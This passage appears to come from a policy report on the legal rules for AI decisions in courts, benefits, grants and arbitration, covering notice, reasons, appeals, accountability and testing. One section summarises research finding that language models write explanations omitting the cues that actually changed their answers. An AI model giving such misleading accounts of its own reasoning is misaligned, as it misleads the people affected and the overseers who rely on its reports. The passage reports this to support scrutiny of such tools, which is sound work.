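The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies its strictest rules only to "high-risk" systems, whether or not the software decides alone. It lists most of these systems by purpose, including those that help judges or arbitrators interpret facts and law, and those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has finished, unless it profiles people. The table uses examples from the European Commission's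 *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services* pages.

| Treatment | Courts | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafts a judgment, or suggests how precedents apply to the facts | Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, or flags claims for investigation |
| Listed but exempt | Sorts new claims by type, or improves the style of a judge's draft | Summarises medical reports that the official must also review |
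| Not listed | Transcribes hearings, or builds a chronology from the evidence | Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement |

In the benefits examples, a triage system that flags claims counts as high-risk even though an official then investigates, because the flag decides who faces delay and possible refusal. The treatment of chronologies is more doubtful, because a chronology may leave something out.

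These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply. A private arbitration body might never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change its tool.

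### Notice

The GDPR requires institutions to tell people about automated decisions that Article 22 covers. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require them to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Online platforms already have to disclose automation in their statements of reasons. But if a person makes the final decision and the tool is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, neither that Act's high-risk rules nor the GDPR rule on automated decisions requires notice.

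The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* compares courts' own policies on AI. Colombia requires judges and court staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tool they used and how. Judges in New Zealand do not need to disclose their use of generative AI, and those in England and Wales do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The High Court of Kerala, in India, tells courts to record every use of an AI tool and how a person verified the output, so there is evidence even if the parties receive no notice.

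The English approach treats the model like a law clerk, whose help judges don't usually disclose. That is reasonable on a point of law, because the judgment sets out the argument and the losing party can challenge it, whoever drafted it. It is less reasonable when the judge decides which witness to believe or how long a sentence should be, because a model's summary could influence that choice without leaving any trace in the judgment. In the Quebec arbitration, the losing side had grounds to suspect AI only because the award cited authorities that did not exist.

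In the United States, the humanities grantees whose funding DOGE cancelled learned about ChatGPT's role only because some of them sued. No general federal law required the agency to tell them.

Notice can also be too vague to help. CRANE, the British cybersecurity network, told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment. That could describe a tool that checks page limits or one that rejects half of the proposals before anyone reads them. Applicants needed to know what the tools would do and whether anyone would read a proposal that scored badly.

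### Reasons

The main European ruling on explanations began with a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet did not give the customer meaningful information about how it reached that rating.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the court's judgment, sets out what a company owes a person whose credit it has assessed automatically. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade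 secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot contain a blanket exclusion of trade secrets from the right of access.

Suppose the company tells a customer, "We refused you because you have lived at your address for four months, and we would have accepted you after twelve." The customer can check the four months, correct the figure if it is wrong, or argue that the rule is unfair. If the company gave them a file containing the scoring formula instead, they would need an expert to do any of this.

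The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the institution for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that an official makes based on the system's output. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

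It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the July amendments left the Act's general starting date unchanged. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An institution that refuses an explanation before then has a plausible defence.

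BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should contain enough information to show whether the institution broke the law, for example by failing to oversee the system. It wants institutions to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse a request. These are proposals for guidelines, and Article 86 itself only gives people a right to obtain an explanation.

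American agencies have a much older duty to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency did not draw a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The court judges the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency cannot defend its decision with new reasons after someone sues, whether its lawyers or a chatbot wrote them.

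Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, told a panel reported by Government Executive that "black box" systems could make it hard for a court to see that connection. This is a problem when the model's output is the only basis for a decision, but it matters less when officials use a model to find evidence that they then assess themselves. Agencies already rely on complicated climate and economic models, and courts often accept these if the agency explains its assumptions and answers serious criticism.

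### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any result, but the explanation may not describe what produced that result. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "A", followed by a new question. The models often switched to "A" even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In another test, including a user's wrong guess in the question lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

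Models that reason at length before answering can also leave out of their written reasoning something that changed their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by placing hints about the answer in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old and the rates may differ for current ones, but an institution should not assume that the problem has gone away.

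A false reason can be worse for a rejected applicant than no reason. If a model marks a proposal down because of the university's name but generates an explanation that the methods lack detail, the applicant will rewrite the methods and be rejected again.

People give incomplete reasons too. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy for the defendant, though it probably affected some of their decisions. Courts deal with this mainly by asking whether the stated reasons are good enough to support the result, and American courts rarely inquire into what an official was really thinking. One exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the government's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived.

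An official who reads the file and finds that the model's reason is correct can honestly adopt it, regardless of how the model reached its result. But officials who paste the reason into a letter without checking it, as DOGE's staff did with their spreadsheet, don't know whether it is true or whether it played any part in the result.

Changing the file and running the model again is a better way to find out what affected the verdict than asking the model. If a proposal passes in 4 of 20 runs with the university's name and in 15 of 20 without it, the name clearly mattered, even if none of the model's explanations mentions it. The CJEU suggested something close to this test when it referred to the effect of different data. The test has limits, because someone has to think of the right change, and removing a passage can alter the meaning of what remains. Testers also need to run the same version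 of the model that judged the original.

### A chance to contest the result

The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Two cases show how this due process rule applies to scores.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* summarises the conditions: the score may not be the deciding factor, the judge must give independent reasons, and the report to the judge must warn about the tool's secret method, its reliance on group data and its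 possible bias.

The court also reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers. A defendant who checks this information can correct a wrong number of arrests, but cannot tell whether the program gives arrests too much weight, which would produce a bad score even from accurate information.

The Houston school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and it could fire teachers whose results were low. The company kept the calculations secret, and the district did not check them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify scores that could get them fired. The district later settled and agreed not to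 fire teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

The different results make sense because Loomis could check the inputs and the appeal court accepted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, whereas the teachers could verify almost nothing about a score that could end their employment. The Houston court suggested that a public body that cannot offer fair procedure while using a secret algorithm should stop using it for such decisions. It did not require the company to reveal its trade secrets.

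In any system that ranks people, correcting one result can affect others. Houston's school district warned in its guidance that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would change other teachers' scores. The district therefore treated errors as too expensive to fix. A funder that ranks applications for a fixed budget has a similar problem, since moving one proposal above the funding line pushes another below it.

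A person can also contest the tool itself. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner objected to risk assessments developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court found that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to keep accurate information, because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. For language models, this kind of challenge is more suitable than a series of individual appeals, because a model repeats the same weakness in many cases. But it requires evidence about a whole group, which a single rejected applicant rarely has.

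The same model would usually produce the same result if run again, so an individual appeal needs a fresh assessment by someone who does more than read the first result.

### A human decision

Article 22 comes closest to a right to a human decision, but a human may become involved only after the software has decided, and only if the affected person asks. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require this involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In *Loomis*, the court required judges to give independent reasons. Neither rule requires testing whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

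In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have such a right. He argues that human decisions are often opaque and biased too, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be a better aim. His argument is persuasive where someone can measure the outcome, such as whether defendants return to court. It is much less persuasive for standards like "novel" or "reasonable", because nobody can calibrate a model against an answer that people legitimately dispute. In those cases, a person may want a human decision because someone with the authority to decide what the standard means should do so and be accountable for it.

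In arbitration, the parties' agreement takes the place of most of these claims. Private arbitrators in the United States generally do not owe the parties constitutional due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, not private arbitrators. Two construction companies that choose the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator know they are using a model and have agreed to its procedure, including the steps they never see.

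This is a reasonable bargain if both sides understand it and could have refused. It would be a poor one for a consumer who accepted an arbitration clause in a long online contract years before the dispute. People who agree to arbitration also haven't agreed to the secret use of a model, and the Quebec award failed because the parties had chosen a person to decide. The AI Act's list includes systems that arbitrators use in much the same way as judges, so parties in the EU may eventually receive notice and explanations whatever their contract says.

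### One rejected grant applicant

Suppose a public funder in an EU country uses a model to reject 100 of 200 proposals, as CRANE rejected half of its applications in Britain. One of the 100 comes from a researcher who asked for €50,000, and nobody has read the proposal.

Article 22 might help her, because software alone rejected the proposal. The funder could argue that it judged a document and not a person, especially if her university was the formal applicant. But the CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, and a score for her research ideas seems similar. She would also have to show that the rejection affected her significantly. It helps her that the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* obtained a ruling on explanations after being refused a phone contract of only €10 a month, but there is no comparable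 ruling on research grants.

If she wins on both points, the funder must show that a law authorises the automation, that she explicitly consented to it, or that a contract with her made it necessary. A line in the call for proposals saying that the funder "may use AI tools" would probably not count as explicit consent. She could demand to know how the model used her data and to have a person look at the proposal.

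If an official spends five minutes on each rejected proposal and has real authority to rescue it, the decision may no longer be solely automated. The researcher could then lose most of her rights under Article 22, even though five minutes is too short to read the proposal. The AI Act probably would not fill the gap, because a small research grant is hardly the kind of essential benefit it covers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) state that a system for evaluating responses to a request for proposals is not high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. The system would be high-risk if it in effect selected or evaluated the person instead of the proposal. A fellowship that pays the winner's salary is closer to recruitment, which the Act lists as high-risk, and so is the suggested use of AI by funders to compare researchers'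 careers.

CRANE's real applicants came under British law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has changed. The Act allows more automated decisions than Article 22 does, but people subject to a significant decision still have the right to be informed about it, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If a grant rejection counts as significant, CRANE's applicants had a legal claim to the human review that they won by protesting.

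An American applicant would have less protection. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, and hoping for a grant does not create one. A federal agency must still act rationally and may not reject a proposal because of its viewpoint, as the humanities ruling confirmed for existing grants. But agencies have wide discretion over research spending, and neither rule applies to private foundations.

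The EU's research programmes let applicants request a review within 30 days, but only of whether the funder followed its procedure, not of the experts' scientific judgment. A clear rule on AI therefore gives applicants a procedural ground for complaint. An applicant to the European Research Council cannot use this process to argue that a reviewer undervalued her idea, but if she found out that the reviewer had asked a model to evaluate it, she could complain that this broke the council's rules.

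Authors depend even more on such procedures. Many journals consider appeals. A rejected author can usually submit the paper elsewhere, which makes it harder to argue that one rejection had a significant effect. In the AAAI conference's pilot, authors rejected in the first phase could not respond to the AI review.

A funder could voluntarily meet all four claims with little extra work. It could state in the call for proposals that a model will reject half of them, tell each rejected applicant which criteria the proposal fell short on, and offer a reading by someone who has not seen the score. Reading all 100 rejected proposals once would take about 27 hours, but if only 20 applicants asked for a reading, theirs would take a little over five.

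The cheaper version, in which only applicants who ask get a human reading, protects fewer people. In the earlier example, about six of the 100 rejected proposals were in the experts' top 20. If those six applicants were no more likely to ask than the others, only one of them, on average, would get a human reading. The funder would also have to finish these readings before awarding the money, or hold some back for any applicant who turned out to deserve it.

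## Who answers for a model's verdict, and who can check it?

The institution that acts on a model's verdict should usually answer for it, because it chose the tool, the standard and the threshold. But it can explain a mistake only if it kept the right records and its contracts let it test the software. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom now require government bodies to have some of these safeguards. Many US agencies have left the required information blank, and the only penalty for a US agency that ignores the rules is having to stop using the tool.

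### How each party can blame another

Suppose a funder's model scores a strong proposal 6.4, below the threshold of 6.5, and an official signs the rejection letter. The official can say the funder told staff to rely on the scores. The funder can say it bought the tool from a contractor who promised it worked. The contractor can reply that the funder wrote the rubric and another company trained the model. That company can point to its terms of service, which typically make customers responsible for checking the output.

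| Party | What it controls | What would reveal its part in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Official or editor who signs | Whether anyone reads the file | A log of what the person opened and changed |
| Institution | The rubric, the threshold and the choice of tool | Judging the case again with a different rubric or threshold |
| Contractor | The prompt and the software around the model | Comparing the original file with the text the model received |
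| Model developer | Training and updates | Giving the same prompt to other models and versions |

If the contractor's software dropped a table of results when converting the PDF, the contractor is mostly at fault. But the official could have caught the mistake by reading the proposal, so more than one party can be to blame.

Contractors often help build the AI systems that governments use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that they helped develop 72% of the US government's deployed AI uses for which there is information about who built them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside vendors developed 38% of the 409 systems on Canada's federal AI register, and that Microsoft alone accounted for 46 systems.

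### Where to put the responsibility

The simplest rule makes the institution fully responsible for the model's verdict. The judge in the humanities grants case took this approach when she held that ChatGPT's classifications became the government's own once officials adopted them. A rejected applicant then knows whom to challenge and does not have to work out which company caused the error.

However, an institution may have to answer for software it cannot inspect or change. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. The disaster agency FEMA bought one tool through an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Officials on Maven, a military AI programme, began without clear written requirements and found they could not hold vendors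 to weekly deliverables. Few of the 13 tools judge people or proposals, but a funder with a vague contract would have the same problem.

Another option is to blame the person who signed the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Blaming the signer is fair when they are a judge or arbitrator, who has the power to decide and can refuse to use the tool, but less fair when they are a junior official with one day to approve 200 files.

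The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* instead makes a senior official responsible for the whole system, either the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or someone else the department's head names. The US rules require an official to sign a statement accepting the risk of each high-impact tool. A senior official can usually change the threshold or hire more reviewers, which the person signing the letters cannot do.

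Courts can also hold the contractor directly responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant sue a company whose software screens applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The EU AI Act divides duties between the companies that supply high-risk systems and the institutions that use them. Both approaches cover faults that the institution cannot fix, but a claimant may then face two opponents who blame each other. Claimants would have an easier time if the institution answered for the error and then recovered its costs from the contractor, but this works only if the contract specifies what the tool must achieve.

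### What an outsider needs to see

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompt and rubric | Whether the model answered the right question |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the results |
| Threshold | How close the case was, and how many others were as close |
| Input, as the model received it | Missing pages, lost tables or hidden instructions |
| Logs | The model's original output and what people did with it |
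| Error rates by group | Whether mistakes fall more heavily on some people |

The prompt is often the most revealing record. DOGE asked ChatGPT whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and that wording explains many of the odd answers. The logs matter because running the model again may not reproduce the verdict, even with the same settings, and the provider may have withdrawn the version used.

Many institutions have too few cases to reliably compare a model's error rates between groups. Suppose a funder checks 100 strong proposals from native English speakers and 100 from other applicants, and finds that the model wrongly rejected 10 of the first group and 20 of the second. With groups of this size, a gap much smaller than that could easily be due to chance. A funder with 200 applications a year would have far fewer than 200 strong ones, so it would need to combine several years' results.

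Public registers rarely contain this much. Das and colleagues found that 24% of the entries on Canada's register did not specify the system's data, and that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents mentions what happens "when certain criteria are met" but omits the criteria, which an outsider would need to know. US entries are typically one sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*.

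A lawsuit may force an agency to reveal more. Skerry notes that a US court could require an agency that used AI in rulemaking to explain how it prompted the tool and whether staff checked the output. But few people can afford to sue to find out whether they have a case.

### Reasons to keep some of it secret

Grant applications contain unpublished ideas, and court and benefit files contain private information, so an institution can't simply publish its inputs and logs. But it can give each applicant their own file and the model's output on it, let auditors see everything under a duty of confidentiality, and publish the rubric and overall error rates. It should leave out error rates for very small groups, since these could identify someone.

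Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, because outsiders can test a model without seeing its code, such as by using planted cases or altered files. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that sets the US rules, requires agencies to use such methods when they cannot get the code, model or data. Canada's directive goes further by requiring departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to test every released version when an audit or court case calls for it, and to let outside experts do so.

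The risk of gaming depends on what the institution reveals and when. Applicants should know the criteria, since addressing them usually improves a proposal. If they also know the exact prompt and which model is used, they can tailor their text to the model's scores. A funder could therefore publish the prompt after the round and write a new one for the next. To prove that it hadn't changed the prompt during the round, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt at the start, a short code that anyone can later recompute from the published prompt.

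### Three sets of government rules

The table compares the US memo, Canada's directive as it stood in April 2024, and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools | AI that is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Systems that assist or replace an official's judgment in decisions about clients | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly |
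| Before use | Testing, an impact assessment, and a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool | A published impact assessment, tests for bias, and a published expert review unless the risk is low | No test required |
| What the public sees | An inventory entry, and summaries of any exemptions | The assessment and at least a summary of the review | A record of how the tool works and who is responsible for it |
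| If a body ignores the rules | It must stop using the tool | The Treasury Board can impose consequences on institutions and individuals | No legal penalty |

Canada's requirements increase with the risk. The impact assessment puts each system at one of four levels, from the first, where the effects of its decisions are brief and reversible, to the fourth, where they are permanent. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth.

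The American rules exempt pilot programs if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out "when possible", so a pilot can still affect someone who did not agree to it. Canada exempts only systems in test environments.

None of these rules covers judges' rulings, journals or private arbitration.

### How well governments comply

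US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics examined all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not, and found that agencies reported testing before deployment for only 45, an impact assessment for 37 and a way to appeal for 16. Agencies had left about 71% of the entries for each safeguard blank.

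An agency that leaves an entry blank may still have done the work. In December 2024, under similar rules from the Biden administration, agencies reported impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that affected rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. Agencies are unlikely to have stopped most of that work within a year, so they have probably become worse at reporting it. But outsiders can't tell whether an unreported test took place.

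The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that reporters contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy instead relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

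The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested tool cannot rely on the memo in court. Enforcement mostly consists of critical reports. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed it had no AI to list, although it was using at least one AI system (MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*). The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, and in September its inspector general said it still needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

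Even official auditors can be refused records. In *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that GAO did not get all the records it needed when it reviewed DOGE's access to data at six agencies, and that two agencies disputed its authority to investigate.

In Canada, The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published impact assessments. That count was made before January 2025, when the bill the article discusses lapsed. It can't be compared directly with the 409 systems now on the register, because many of those systems are still in development or don't help make decisions about people. The register covers 42 of the federal government's more than 200 institutions.

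The UK made its standard mandatory for government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 records had been published as of January 2025. More have followed, including one for Consult, a consultation tool. That record names the model, describes each step and includes test results, even unflattering ones. It is much more useful to an outsider than a one-sentence entry in the American inventory.

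### When a human reviewer exempts the tool

The phrase "a principal basis" gives agencies a lot of discretion to decide that a tool is not high-impact. The memo says a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the output. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that such a tool can summarise candidates and recommend some without being subject to the minimum safeguards.

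OPM's reasoning is circular in practice. An agency that assumes its reviewers exercise independent judgment is exempt from the testing and monitoring that might show they don't. In the Greek experiment, many teachers failed to fully correct a wrong grade even though they could see the student's answers.

The same gap can apply to grants. The US health department has a tool that scans grant applications for conflicts with the administration's policies, a task similar to the one DOGE gave ChatGPT. According to Schneier on Security, the department does not classify the tool as high-impact.

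Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Canada's directive does roughly this by covering any system that assists an official's judgment. This broader test covers many harmless tools, but Canada's four levels keep the burden on them fairly light.

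### A sound test before use

An institution can start by testing the model on past cases, preferably ones from after the model's training ended. At least two experts should judge each case again without seeing the model's verdict or the original decision. How often the experts agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the model. GAO notes that, under US purchasing guidance, agencies should withhold the test data from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the tool to it.

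The institution then has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a funder thinks that rejecting a strong proposal does nine times as much harm as sending a weak one to reviewers. If p is the chance that a proposal is strong, the model should reject it only when

9 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be below 10%. A score of 6.4 is not a probability, so the funder must use the past cases to find out how often proposals with that score were strong. If even the lowest-scoring proposals are strong more than 10% of the time, the funder should not let the model reject any.

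The next step is a trial run in which the model judges new cases while people decide them as before, without seeing its output. The trial can reveal problems that old files do not contain, such as a new type of application or a document the software can't read.

The institution should also decide before it sees the results what would make it abandon the tool, because people are tempted to excuse a bad result after paying for a tool. For example, experts could read 100 of the proposals that the model would have rejected, and the funder could abandon the tool if five or more are strong. Under this rule, the funder would abandon the tool about 98% of the time if 10% of all the model's rejections are strong proposals, and about 5% of the time if only 2% are.

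Testing has to continue after launch because models and applicants change. Canada requires a new impact assessment after a significant modification, according to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Dussert suggests having other models monitor the output continuously and withdrawing a model when its scores fall. But the four small models Dussert tested as monitors agreed with the reference answers only 52–69% of the time, so people would still have to check a sample.

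### Who has tested their tools this way

Consult comes closest, since its developers compared its output with human labels and then checked it in live consultations before any wider release. The AAAI conference tested its AI reviewer on planted flaws but did not give human reviewers the same test. UKRI plans to begin with past applications. Canada's register lists several legal research tools only as pilots, and Das and colleagues report that evaluations are comparing the tools' output with ordinary human work.

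There is no known test of DOGE's prompt or of the tool that rejected half of CRANE's applications. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has no publicly known error rate.

Few institutions are publicly known to have dropped a tool because it did not help enough. The Department of Veterans Affairs did so in January 2023, when it retired SoKAT, a suicide prevention tool that did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. But GAO found that the officials did not write down what they had learned, although the department was acquiring several other AI tools for suicide prevention.
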